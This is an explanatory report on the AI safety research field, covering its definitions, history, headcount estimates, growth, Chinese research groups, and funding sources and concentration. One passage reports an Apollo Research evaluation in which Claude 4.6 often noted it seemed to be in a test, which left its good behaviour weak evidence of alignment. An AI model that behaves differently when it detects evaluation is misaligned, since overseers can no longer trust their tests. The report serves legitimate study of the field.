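# Cooperation in AI safety research: why the field has stayed small and divided, and what would change that

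## What AI safety research is and what the "cottage industry" claim says

Artificial intelligence (AI) safety research aims to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems, whether from the systems' own behaviour or from people who misuse them. The field is small, with perhaps 1,100 full-time equivalents worldwide in 2025, spread across companies, universities, nonprofits and government institutes. (A full-time equivalent, or FTE, is one person working full time or several part-timers whose hours add up to one full-time job.) Observers often call the field a cottage industry, meaning that it consists of many small groups working separately and short of money, beside a very large AI industry. They usually also recommend that the groups pool their work.

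### Definitions and an example

Technical safety work studies and changes AI systems. Non-technical safety work covers policy, governance and advocacy. For example, *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) examines how companies and governments could agree in advance on what each will do when an attempt to prevent harm fails. This is a question about institutions that experiments on models would not answer.

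For the technical side there is a recent map. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to a research agenda around a meeting in Singapore in May 2026. Its lead writers, Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, leave policy research out and sort the rest into four areas:

- Risk assessment: measuring how likely and how severe a harm is, for instance by testing how much a model would help someone carry out a cyberattack.
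- Development: specifying what a system should do, building it to that specification and checking the result before release. Filtering weapons-related text out of the training data belongs here.
- Control: watching a system once it is in use, and stepping in when it goes wrong.
- Societal resilience: preparing everyone else for failures and misuse, for instance by screening commercial orders for synthetic DNA. The writers gave this area its own heading in 2026 because incidents had grown and prevention alone was not enough.

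They also limit the subject to work that makes AI more trustworthy and not merely more powerful. That distinction is blurry in practice. The same agenda names doubts about reliability as a leading obstacle to the adoption of AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. A company that makes its agents more reliable is therefore doing both safety research and product development, and anyone who counts safety researchers has to decide whether to include its engineers.

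Alignment is the part of technical work that tries to get an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend, though definitions vary. Casper and colleagues define it by intended behaviour, goals and values, and add that current work mostly concerns behaviour. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, from the news outlet Transformer, describes it more broadly as making AI act in accordance with human values. If alignment is defined by intent, safety is the wider term, because a model that faithfully helps its user plan a cyberattack is doing what that user intends but is still dangerous.

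Some writers define AI safety more narrowly. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) gives a history of "AI existential safety", which covers only risks morally comparable to human extinction or worse.

One example of technical work is a test by Apollo Research, an organisation that examines other developers' models. Apollo tested Anthropic's Claude 4.6 for signs of misalignment. Such tests typically put a model in an invented situation where it has something to gain by misbehaving, and researchers then study what it does and writes. Claude 4.6 frequently remarked that it seemed to be in a test. Good behaviour is weak evidence of alignment if the model has recognised the test and adjusted. Casper and colleagues report that Apollo concluded its evaluations could not provide reliable evidence of the model's actual alignment. The result left other researchers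 to work out how to remove the cues that give a test away, build tests that are harder to game, and spot suspicious behaviour while a test runs. Getting this result took both Anthropic, which owned the model, and Apollo, which had not built it.

### Who does the work

Frontier companies (those that train the most capable models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) employ their own safety teams. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance for AI agents, they invest heavily in alignment research, safeguards and red teaming (attacking a system to find its weak points).

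Universities have groups led by individual professors, as well as a few dedicated centres. Their researchers have more intellectual freedom than company staff but far less computing power.

Nonprofits try to keep some of that freedom while working faster. METR tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities, Redwood Research runs technical projects, and the Center for AI Safety supplies infrastructure and training to researchers elsewhere.

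Government institutes test models and give states their own understanding of the risks. The UK has the AI Security Institute, and the United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of the national standards agency.

People often move among these organizations. Paul Christiano earned a doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley, and led a team at OpenAI that worked on aligning language models. He then founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, where METR began as a project, and later became head of safety at the US government's institute. He has since returned to the center and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

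### A short history

Until 1950, worries about dangerous thinking machines appeared only in fiction, according to the online chronology *Timeline of AI safety*. Over the next half-century, scientists and technologists such as I. J. Good, Vernor Vinge and Bill Joy commented on these worries, but nobody had a job working on them.

That changed in 2000, when Eliezer Yudkowsky founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley. In 2003 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published the thought experiment of the paperclip maximiser, a machine that pursues the harmless-sounding goal of making paperclips at the expense of everything else. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed, opened in 2005. A university computer science department followed in 2016, when Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, founded the Center for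 Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at Berkeley. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics considered the field "very fringe".

Companies joined universities in doing safety research. From the early 2010s DeepMind, founded in 2010 and later part of Google, gave people interested in alignment more resources and research time than a university could. OpenAI built up its safety work in the second half of the decade, and Anthropic followed in 2021. Governments joined last. The UK launched its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 at an international summit at Bletchley Park, and the United States set up a counterpart at about the same time. In 2024 several governments agreed to link such institutes in a network. In 2025 the UK renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, and the United States also renamed its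 own.

The two oldest organisations no longer do technical research. The Future of Humanity Institute closed in 2024, and MIRI turned to governance and public communication after its leaders concluded that further AI development would by default end in human extinction. Public attention, however, has grown. *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026) describes how a post by Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, drew 159 million views in September 2026 and put the risk of catastrophe at the centre of public conversation. More attention does not in itself add research capacity, but descriptions of AI safety as a neglected fringe subject need checking again, even if they are only two years old.

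### What a cottage industry is

The phrase "cottage industry" comes from the history of manufacturing. Before factories, according to the reference publisher EBSCO, many craftspeople made whole products in a shop at home. Others worked under the putting-out system, in which a merchant bought wool or flax and distributed it to rural households. They spun or wove it at their own pace, and the merchant collected and paid for the finished goods. Peasants could afford the simple equipment, EBSCO notes, including spinning wheels and even the plain looms of the seventeenth century. Factories replaced this arrangement by bringing workers and costly machines under one roof and splitting the work into steps, which raised output per worker.

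A literal cottage industry has many small independent producers, little division of labour and no shared facilities. Calling safety research a cottage industry implies that it shares all three features: each group picks its own question, builds its own tests, runs them and writes up the results, and the groups have no common laboratory like the particle accelerators that physicists share.

The cottage industry comparison fits less well for tools. Training a frontier model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars in computing, according to Transformer, so no outside group owns the models it most wants to study. Outside groups need model access, meaning a company's permission to examine a model beyond ordinary use, for example by studying its internals or a version without safeguards. This is closer to the putting-out system, in which the merchant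 owned the wool, than to the independent craftsman's shop. Some of the small groups in the comparison are also safety teams inside the companies that own the models.

The label "cottage industry" does not by itself prove that anything is wrong. In parts of Switzerland, guild workshops remained important for complex, high-quality goods long after the putting-out system had taken over much of the textile trade. Research might also be a complex product that suits small workshops.

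People who want AI safety research to be larger tend to have "big science" in mind. *Building Big Science from the Bottom Up*, an essay on how AI safety might grow, traces the term to Alvin Weinberg in 1961. It means research that requires large resources, shared infrastructure and wide collaboration, usually with government involvement. The Manhattan Project and the Human Genome Project are the standard examples.

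### The claim in five premises

Spelled out, the cottage-industry claim contains five statements:

1. The field is small: few people and organisations do the work, compared with the problem or with the industry that builds the systems.
2. It is underfunded: more money would buy useful research that nobody is doing now.
3. It is fragmented: groups work apart, know too little about each other's projects and leave gaps between them.
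4. Incentives keep it so: companies, universities and funders each have reasons to carry on as they are, so the field will not simply grow out of its condition.
5. Pooling would make it more productive: the same people and money would achieve more together than apart.

Each premise can be true or false regardless of the others. Fifty researchers in one building would be a small but well-connected field. A sudden rise in donations, such as the one in 2026, can end a shortage of money within months while the number of trained people barely changes. The field could be fragmented simply because it is young, in which case incentives have little to do with it and the problem will resolve with time. Separate groups might also be what a young science needs, in which case pooling would do harm even though the field is fragmented. The premises also lead to different practical conclusions. Someone who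 accepts only the first two should want more grants and more training. The case for a joint institute depends on the premise about pooling, whatever the size of the field.

How small the field looks depends heavily on the definition. The online post *PSA*, which argues that almost nobody works directly on aligning superintelligent AI, classifies capability tests, risk assessments, policy and much else as indirect work. The broad definition includes all of it. Some subfields can be tiny under either definition. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* guesses that no more than fifty people worldwide study full time how groups of interacting AI agents fail.

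"Underfunded" also needs a standard to be judged against. Casper and colleagues write that investment in AI capabilities continues to outpace safety efforts, which is surely right. But that gap does not show that there are good researchers available to spend another million dollars.

People in the field have long complained that it is fragmented. *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, an index of research programmes, begins by regretting that there is almost no common knowledge of what everyone is doing and why, or of what people have abandoned. *Building Big Science from the Bottom Up* calls the coverage of the problem "somewhat disjoint", and *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) finds a divide between safety researchers and those who study the ethics of AI. Transformer describes nearly the opposite, a community concentrated in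 London and the San Francisco Bay Area whose members share offices, donors and often homes. Both descriptions can be right, because a close-knit group can have few ties to outsiders and can also lack a shared record of who is working on what.

The premise about incentives rests on two ideas from economics. A public good benefits everyone, whether or not they paid for it, and is not used up when someone uses it. A published method for telling whether a model has detected that it is being tested would be a public good, because every developer could use it without leaving less for rivals. In a collective action problem, each party does best by not contributing, even though all would gain if everyone contributed.

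Suppose, using invented numbers, that five companies can each spend 10 on a safety method and publish it, and that each published method is worth 4 to every company. A company that acts alone spends 10 and gets 4. If all five act, each spends 10 and gets 20, a gain of 10. But a company that sits out while the other four publish gets 16 and spends nothing. Each company does better by holding back, whatever the others do, but if all five hold back, no method is published and they all miss the gain of 10.

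The argument depends on that 4. If a company would gain more than 10 from its own work, perhaps because customers will not buy a model that misbehaves, it does the research anyway. It may then keep the result secret, in which case the result is not a public good. So the premise is most plausible for research that mostly benefits others. Mengesha makes a similar argument about preparations for AI emergencies, expecting systematic underinvestment because the benefits are diffuse and the costs concentrated. Applying that argument to research in general requires a further step. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) adds that companies in a race may cut back on safety whether or not they mean to, a danger OpenAI acknowledged in its own charter, and proposes joint safety research as one remedy.

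Support for pooling so far consists mostly of expert opinion and analogy. The specialists who took part in *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), a study of research with human participants in AI safety and ethics, favoured integrated partnerships between universities and companies over separate efforts. Center for AI Safety's *Field Building Projects* describes the whole problem as too large for any single laboratory. Casper and colleagues point to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for sales but cooperate on safety information and standards. Casper and colleagues limit their argument to work that gives little competitive edge and involves no sensitive intellectual property, which excludes much of what companies know about their own models.

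Transformer warns that research already clusters around a few favoured ideas because the same small group of people funds it, does it and judges it. A joint programme run by that group could make the clustering worse.

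## How many people and centres work on AI safety

The most detailed public count of the field is Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, published in September 2025. McAleese estimated that the equivalent of about 600 full-time people worked on technical AI safety and 500 on non-technical AI safety. McAleese's previous count, from 2022, was about 300 technical and 100 non-technical.

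Nobody seems to have published a full recount in 2026. The nearest thing is a much cruder guess about the AI companies in a Bloomberg column. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026) suggested that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred at most. McAleese's figures for Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta add up to only 110. Neither number comes from company records.

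### How McAleese counted

McAleese looked for organisations with Google and with Gemini Deep Research, an AI tool that searches the web and compiles reports. Ryan Kidd of MATS, a fellowship that trains safety researchers, also shared some data. McAleese then checked each organisation's team page, LinkedIn and recent publications, and estimated its number of FTEs by "an intuitive guess". The results show this guessing, since 30 of the 66 active technical organisations have a size that is a multiple of five, compared with about 13 expected by chance.

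McAleese's first version listed 70 technical organisations with 645 FTEs, about 620 of them at organisations that were still active, and 45 non-technical organisations with 489. After readers pointed out mistakes, McAleese changed the totals to 629 technical FTEs (604 active) and 500 non-technical ones. The corrected technical table has 69 rows. Three of these organisations, including MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, had stopped doing technical research by 2025, which leaves 66. Five of the 66 are also in the non-technical table, so the two tables contain about 106 separate active organisations.

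The UK's AI Security Institute is the largest technical organisation listed, with 50 technical staff and another 25 people on policy. Anthropic follows with 40, METR with 31, and Google DeepMind with 30. Apart Research, which runs research hackathons and fellowships, also has 30, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, has 29. The largest non-technical organisations listed are the European AI Office (50), which oversees the EU's rules for general-purpose models, and the Centre for the Governance of AI (40), a research nonprofit.

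An error in one row makes little difference to the total. The first version listed Apart Research twice, with 10 people and with 40. McAleese deleted one row and changed the other to 30, and the published total fell from 645 to 629, or about 2.5%. The sum of the rows actually fell by 20, but the first published total had been 4 too low. The table lists 10 people at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, but one of its members commented that the right number was about 18. Using that number would add about 8 people, or 1.3%.

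An error that affects many rows in the same direction matters more. The table lists 14 university groups with 125 people in total. If McAleese underestimated all of them as much as the Berkeley centre, the technical field has another 100 people, or 17% more than the table shows. This seems quite possible, because university websites are often out of date and outsiders can't easily tell which doctoral students work on safety.

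### How fast the field is growing

McAleese fitted curves to data for 2010 to 2025 and found that the number of technical organisations had grown by 24% a year and the number of technical FTEs by 21%. At those rates, the number of organisations doubles about every 3.2 years and the number of FTEs about every 3.6. With continued growth of 21% a year, the 604 technical FTEs would increase to roughly 770 by December 2026 and pass 1,000 in the first half of 2028.

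There is little data for the earlier years. McAleese knew only each organisation's size in 2025 and assumed it had always been that size. Under this assumption, Google DeepMind already had 30 safety researchers when it opened in 2010. A reader who remembered the field in 2015 thought that at most 30 people worked on extreme risks from AI then. The model's figure was about 50, which McAleese agreed was too high.

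This shortcut probably makes growth look slower than it was, since it inflates the figures for the early years. It also means that the curve rises only when someone starts a new organisation, not when existing ones hire, so the 21% mostly measures how quickly people founded organisations, weighted by how large those organisations later became.

For non-technical work, McAleese found that a straight line fitted well, although growth picked up around 2023. McAleese also gave a growth rate of about 30% a year, which must be some kind of average, because a straight line adds the same number of people every year rather than the same percentage.

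Another approach is to ignore the curves and compare the two headcounts. The technical field doubled in three years, which is about 26% a year, and the non-technical field grew fivefold. But the two counts did not cover the same things:

- In 2022 McAleese defined AI safety as work to reduce existential risk. The 2025 list includes bodies with much wider interests, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute, which study many of AI's effects on society. Some of the fivefold growth is therefore a change of definition.
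- The 2022 count had a catch-all group of about 80 independent researchers, academics and trainees. The 2025 tables have no such group, so technical growth was probably faster than the headline numbers suggest.

The 2022 figure for non-technical work was also uncertain. One reader checked the organisations and lowered McAleese's initial estimate of 93 people to about 55, partly because two of the organisations had no full-time non-technical researchers. McAleese removed those two, reduced the figures for some others and added new entries, which brought the total to about 100.

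McAleese's 2025 count also revised the figures for earlier years, raising the estimate of technical researchers in 2016 from fewer than 50 to more than 100. One reader inferred that every count misses people who only come to light later, and suggested that the true number in 2025 might be 50 to 100% higher than McAleese's, or 900 to 1,200 technical FTEs. McAleese attributed the revision partly to a longer list of organisations, which supports the reader's inference, but also to the assumption that organisations stayed the same size over time. The 2025 figure should therefore be corrected upwards, but probably by less than the reader suggested.

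Safety research may be growing more slowly than the rest of AI. Another reader estimated that the workforce making AI more capable grows by 30 to 40% a year, citing OpenAI's growth from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in 2025. If that workforce grows by 35% a year and the safety workforce by 21%, the ratio of safety researchers to capability researchers halves in a little over six years.

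Published papers show the opposite trend. Safety's share of the papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the leading machine learning conferences, rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, based on a language model's classification of titles and abstracts. The 2026 figure does not yet include NeurIPS. Both trends can be correct if most of the growth in safety research is outside the organisations McAleese counted.

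### The size of a typical organisation

The 66 active technical organisations have a mean size of about nine people and a median of five, which is the strongest support for the "cottage" description.

| People in the organisation | Organisations | People in total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 5 | 38 | 128 |
| 6 to 10 | 13 | 117 |
| 11 to 20 | 9 | 149 |
| More than 20 | 6 | 210 |

More than half of the organisations have five people or fewer, but only about a fifth of the researchers work in them. The six largest employ about a third. The median researcher among the 604 works in an organisation of 15 people. Non-technical organisations are a little bigger, with a mean size of 11 people and a median of eight.

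The organisations are also young. Of the 66 technical organisations, 43 were founded in 2022 or later, and these account for about 60% of the people. New organisations are usually small, so these may grow as they age, if they survive.

The median also depends on what counts as one organisation. McAleese listed Jacob Steinhardt's group, Dawn Song's group and the Center for Human-Compatible AI separately, though all three are at Berkeley and together have 24 people. Professors' research groups in many sciences normally have five to ten people, and few would call those sciences cottage industries for that reason alone. Teams of the same size can also have very different resources. Google DeepMind's 30 safety researchers can draw on a large company's computers and engineers, unlike the staff of a 30-person nonprofit.

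In the discussion of the count, McAleese compared AI safety with other technical projects. The Human Genome Project had about 3,000 researchers in about 20 major centres, ITER (the international fusion experiment) has about 2,000 engineers and scientists, and the particle physics laboratory CERN has about 3,000 researchers on site. These figures came from ChatGPT with web search, so they are useful only as rough estimates. McAleese concluded that a few thousand talented people can make progress on a major technical problem, which would put a large enough AI safety field within reach.

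How researchers are organised matters more to the cottage-industry claim than how many there are. The Human Genome Project had about 150 researchers per centre, compared with nine per organisation in AI safety. Even if technical AI safety grew to 3,000 people, they would be spread across more than 300 organisations at the present average size.

Another reader preferred a comparison with climate change, citing 690,900 full-time equivalent green jobs in the UK alone. AI safety looks minute beside that figure, but a third reader objected that most of those jobs are not in research. A like-for-like count of AI safety jobs would include everyone who installs safeguards or checks AI products for faults.

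### Who the count misses and who it should not include

The most important objection came from the Berkeley commenter, who argued that McAleese's figure is really the number of people at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations. It leaves out academics and others who work on safety without using the label, and it includes staff of safety organisations who do something else. The commenter expected the omissions to be a much larger error than the wrong inclusions.

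McAleese agreed that the figure was a proxy and considered adding an "other" category for people such as a language-model researcher who divides their time between ordinary benchmarks and new alignment methods. The commenter replied that part-time work was only part of the problem, because some of the missing researchers work on safety more or less full time but do not describe themselves as safety researchers.

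The conference papers suggest that the commenter was right about the direction. Of 954 safety papers from ICLR and ICML in 2026 whose full text was available, only 150 had an identifiable link to a known safety organisation, training programme or funder, compared with five out of nine in 2019. Some links will have gone unnoticed, and some of these papers have only a loose connection to serious harm from advanced AI. Still, papers without a link would make up less than half of the 2026 total only if a great many links had been missed.

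Readers also complained about the figures for the frontier companies, surprised at how low the estimates were for Anthropic and Google DeepMind. One thought that Google DeepMind's safety team alone had more than 40 people. McAleese had estimated company teams from their research agendas and publications, and accepted that this could miss staff who work on safety only some of the time. It would also miss people whose work the company does not publish, such as engineers who build filters against misuse. The table lists ten non-technical people each for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and has no non-technical entry for Anthropic or xAI. McAleese promised to add more companies.

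Some of the policy figures, on the other hand, are too high. McAleese had estimated 25 people at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, but a researcher there said that the centre covers a very broad range of ethics, governance and humanities topics and that perhaps a quarter of it was relevant. The researcher expected a similar problem with the Ada Lovelace Institute, which the table lists at 15 people. Counting only a quarter of each would remove 30 people, or 6% of the non-technical total. McAleese replied that the entries were already guesses at the relevant fraction of each staff, and that some may have been too generous.

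The technical number is probably too low. The non-technical number could be too high or too low, because it depends heavily on how much of general AI policy counts as safety.

### Chinese research

Readers also noticed that Chinese groups were missing. The technical table has only one, Yaodong Yang's group at Peking University, with ten people. McAleese said the list contained the organisations the search had found, and asked readers to suggest others.

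Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that follows AI safety in China, has counted research papers there for several years. Its report *The State of AI Safety in China* (spring 2024) found an average of nearly 15 technical papers on frontier AI safety a month over the previous six months, and identified 11 key research groups. Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, announced a new edition in July 2026. According to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026), the new edition counted 57 papers in April 2026, up from around 36 in June 2025. It also identified 28 key groups, 20 of them at universities, and found that Shanghai AI Lab had co-authored about one paper in ten.

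If Concordia counted papers the same way each time, monthly output nearly quadrupled in about two years. The rise from 36 to 57 is less reliable because it compares two single months, and researchers tend to release papers around conference deadlines. Paper counts are also an imperfect measure of how many people work in the field. EconoTimes cautions that the figures do not measure full-time jobs outside established institutions, and AI tools now let one researcher write more papers.

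The 28 groups are more useful for correcting McAleese's count. Suppose Yang's group is one of them and the other 27 are missing from McAleese's table. If each has between five and nine people, the table's median and mean, they would add 135 to 243 technical researchers and raise the worldwide technical total by 22 to 40%, far more than any correction to a single row. These sizes are an assumption, and many members of the groups surely work on other things too. Even so, a list with only one Chinese technical group cannot describe the worldwide field well.

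### The answer under three definitions

How many people work on AI safety depends on whom one is willing to call a safety researcher.

| Definition | Who counts | Rough number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Narrow | Full-time technical researchers working on how to make AI systems safe | 400 |
| Middle | Staff of AI safety organisations and teams, technical or not | 1,100 |
| Broad | Anyone who does some safety research, under any label | At least a few thousand, many of them part-time |

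The narrow figure is 400, which is the 604 active technical FTEs minus 100 people at organisations that mainly test models, 21 in AI security, five in forecasting, and 78 at four organisations that largely train or host other researchers (MATS, Apart Research, Constellation and a London centre). Counting only direct work on aligning superintelligent AI, as *PSA* does, would make the figure much smaller. Anyone who thinks testing is the most valuable safety work would reject the narrow definition.

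The middle figure is McAleese's. Chinese groups and larger company teams could raise it to about 1,500 under the same definition.

No one has counted the broad group, but conference papers give a rough estimate. ICLR and ICML accepted 999 safety papers in 2026. Assuming five authors per paper and an average of two papers per author, about 2,500 people wrote them. This estimate leaves out NeurIPS, policy research, unpublished company work and the many safety papers that appear only online, so the broad total is probably higher. The number of full-time equivalents would be much lower than the headcount, because many of these authors spend most of their time on other work.

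Each definition suits a different argument. The narrow one suits the claim that a particular problem is neglected and that one more researcher on it would make a large difference. If the problem is how to control a system more capable than its makers, for example, a paper on chatbot reliability does little to solve it. The middle definition suits practical questions about institutions, such as how much money the field needs for salaries or which organisations a research consortium should invite. The broad definition is better for estimating how much safety knowledge the world produces, since it includes useful results from ordinary computer science departments.

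Comparisons of AI safety with the AI industry are often misleading. In 2022 Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, contrasted about 100 safety researchers with more than 100,000 people working on AI capabilities. He counted safety researchers narrowly but capabilities workers very broadly, and McAleese objected that only people who advance the state of the art should count as capability researchers. When both sides are defined broadly, safety made up about one in twelve machine learning papers at the 2026 conferences. By McAleese's definition of safety, the whole technical field was about a fifth the size of OpenAI in 2025.

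The field is therefore small under the narrow and middle definitions, most clearly in research on aligning very capable systems. The case for calling it small is much weaker under the broad definition, and gets weaker every year as more researchers outside the safety organisations take up the subject.

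## How much money the field receives and who gives it

Philanthropists will probably give AI safety more than $500 million in 2026, whereas the whole field spent about $9 million in 2017. Most of the money comes through a few foundations and advisers, and much of their donors' wealth depends on the value of AI companies. The total from all sources is unknown because the frontier companies do not publish what they spend on safety.

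### The main donors

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, is by far the largest donor. Its money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook, and Cari Tuna, through their foundation Good Ventures. AI safety is one of about a dozen causes that Coefficient supports, and roughly 70 of its 180 staff work on it. By the middle of this decade, Coefficient had given away about $2.8 billion, of which about $336 million (12%) went to AI safety.

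Coefficient is more than doubling its AI safety giving in 2026, but outsiders can't tell exactly how much that is. Its public database listed 184 grants from its main AI fund for 2025 and only 46 for 2026 by July, probably because entries appear late. It also makes grants that it doesn't list.

Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy people on what to support, and most of the money it directs comes from them. According to its website, it had directed $89 million to reducing AI risk between 2018 and the end of 2025, and the total had reached $266 million by June 2026. Longview therefore directed about $177 million in six months, compared with a little over $60 million in all of 2025.

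Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, pays for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which expects to give $20 million to $40 million in 2026. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, plans to give up to $100 million, more than three times what it gave in 2025, though it also supports animal welfare and projects on reason and democracy.

The OpenAI Foundation is the only large new funder. By July 2026 it had announced $130 million in grants, and it plans to give away $1 billion that year across all its causes, which include life sciences and the economic effects of AI. Its "AI resilience" programme covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people as well as the safety of AI models, so only part of it is AI safety research.

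Several smaller funds matter more to individuals and new groups than their size suggests:

| Fund | Amount | Main use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lightcone Commons | About $20 million in its first round, in 2026 | Projects that part-time evaluators choose |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $30 million raised since 2023 | Urgent gaps |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million for its first AI safety programme | Academic research |
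| Long-Term Future Fund | About $6 million a year in the past | Grants of $5,000 to $200,000, often to individuals |
| BlueDot Impact | About $4 million planned for 2026 | Fast grants to people and new projects |
| Manifund | About $3 million in the first half of 2026 | Public proposals, sometimes funded within days |

Longview's giving over half a year, Macroscopic's planned giving, the midpoint of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's range and the first Lightcone round add up to about $327 million. Coefficient gives more than Longview, so including it should bring the total above $500 million. This total counts some money twice, because Moskovitz and Tallinn both pay into Lightcone Commons, and it includes Macroscopic's giving to other causes. But it leaves out the OpenAI Foundation and the second half of Longview's year, which probably add up to more than the overcounting.

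The growth is recent. In 2019 donors connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct charity to where it does the most good, gave the field about $40 million. In 2023 Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund together gave about $80 million. These older figures cover only work on the most extreme risks, so part of the sixfold rise since 2023 comes from counting more kinds of work. Even so, funding has clearly grown faster than the number of technical researchers, which doubled between 2022 and 2025 by McAleese's count.

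### Governments and companies

Public money for AI safety is harder to add up because governments often fund it inside much larger programmes. In April 2023 the UK announced £100 million for the taskforce that became its AI Safety Institute. The US National Science Foundation committed $20 million over 2023 and 2024, a quarter of it from Open Philanthropy. By contrast, trustworthy AI was only one theme of a £117 million British grant for doctoral training in AI, which also covered health, farming, defence and the creative industries, so the full amount should not be counted as safety funding.

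Companies disclose even less, so anyone who wants a figure for their internal safety spending has to guess the size of each safety team and multiply it by the cost of an employee, which is about twice the salary once benefits, offices and equipment are included. For 2023, this method gave about $32 million for DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and a smaller company called Conjecture, with a plausible range of $19 million to $54 million. At $600,000 per person, the 110 company researchers in McAleese's 2025 count would cost $66 million. If the companies employ 300 safety staff, the cost would be $180 million.

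All these figures could be far too low, because the method assumes that company researchers use about as much computing power as those at a nonprofit. One experiment on a frontier model can cost more than a researcher's salary.

Even with better disclosure, safety spending would be hard to define. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains that the company keeps research on safety and interpretability (how models work internally) in-house because it has "both a public benefit component and for-profit value". An accountant could record what such a project cost, but would have to decide how much of that cost to count as safety spending.

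### The ratio of 10,000 to one

Campaigners sometimes say that the world spends $1 on AI safety for every $10,000 it spends on making AI more capable. The origin of this ratio is unclear, and people usually quote it without saying which spending counts as safety and which as capabilities.

The 10,000-to-1 ratio of capabilities spending to safety spending is too high. If donors give $500 million to safety in 2026, the ratio implies that developers spend $5 trillion on capabilities, about a sixth of the annual output of the United States. For 2023, using only the $80 million from the three funds, it implies $800 billion, which is also much too high. The ratio is closest to plausible for 2017, when the field's $9 million would imply $90 billion, but reaching even that figure requires a very generous count of capabilities spending.

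A ratio of about 1,000 to one between capabilities and safety spending is easier to defend if safety spending includes only philanthropy, since spending on AI chips and data centres runs to hundreds of billions of dollars a year. But much of that hardware serves customers rather than training new models, and the ratio leaves out the companies' own safety spending. A good estimate would require the companies' accounts. We can safely say that capabilities receive hundreds of times more money than safety, but nobody knows the ratio to within a factor of several.

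### How concentrated the funding is

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of tech culture and a critic of the AI safety movement, published a map of the field's funding in October 2026. It shows $2.879 billion, of which about 71%, or roughly $2 billion, comes from one funder.

The map's $2.879 billion total combines grants that donors have already paid, transfers between organisations, and commitments that donors expect to pay later, so it does not show how much researchers have received. If a foundation gives $10 million to a regranting fund, which then gives it to a laboratory, counting both payments produces a total of $20 million, although the laboratory has only $10 million to spend. Such transfers are common in AI safety. For example, about 40% of the Long-Term Future Fund's income in 2022 came from Open Philanthropy. Donors may also change their plans or lose the money before they pay their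 commitments.

The finding that one funder dominates is more robust than the estimate of total funding, and older grant records give a similar result. By the middle of this decade, Open Philanthropy had given $336 million to AI safety, the Survival and Flourishing Fund about $53 million, the FTX Future Fund (paid for by a cryptocurrency exchange) about $32 million and the Long-Term Future Fund about $10 million. Open Philanthropy gave 78% of these four funders' combined total.

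Open Philanthropy's share depends a lot on which gifts count. In 2021 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI and other extreme risks, received a cryptocurrency donation worth $665 million. Including it lowers the share to 31%. Someone studying who pays for research could reasonably leave it out, because it was one gift to one advocacy group, but someone studying political influence would want to include it.

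Weiss-Blatt is mainly interested in influence. Her earlier work, described in Fortune (2025), documented hundreds of groups that promote strict regulation of advanced AI or a moratorium on it. She traced much of their money to a small circle of donors in effective altruism, including Moskovitz, Tallinn, the Ethereum creator Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of FTX. By her count, these donors had together spent more than $1 billion on studying or reducing existential risk from AI, with Open Philanthropy "by far" the largest donor. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, used her research to argue that public distrust of AI is manufactured, and Open Philanthropy objected.

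A map of grants is not enough evidence for Sacks's conclusion. It can show who paid for a campaign, but not how many people changed their minds because of it, or how many already distrusted AI because of their jobs or their children's schoolwork. Weiss-Blatt's narrower point is better supported. When dozens of organisations with different names warn about the same danger, readers may assume they are independent, so it is useful to know that many have the same donor.

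The Bull Moose Project, a conservative group, gives much larger totals. It reports that a network of donors centred on Coefficient has spent $5.9 billion and pledged another $37.8 billion. The blog post *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* called the New York Post's coverage of this report deceptive. By the report's own breakdown, $611 million of the $5.9 billion, about a tenth, went to candidates, political groups and AI safety organisations. Most of the rest presumably went to causes that have little to do with AI, since AI safety has been a minority of Coefficient's giving.

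Because funding is concentrated, a few people decide which projects happen. Coefficient and Longview find most of their grants through their own research rather than through applications, and Macroscopic does not answer most proposals. A group that these donors overlook can apply to the Survival and Flourishing Fund or one of the smaller funds. Those have much less to give, so anyone who needs $10 million for a project has very few places to ask.

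Donors did not necessarily want funding to be this concentrated. Coefficient has been looking for other philanthropists to work with, and Longview exists partly to recruit them. But so far, the public's growing interest in AI has brought in few large new donors apart from the OpenAI Foundation. If Coefficient halved its AI safety giving, its share of the funding would fall, but less research would get done.

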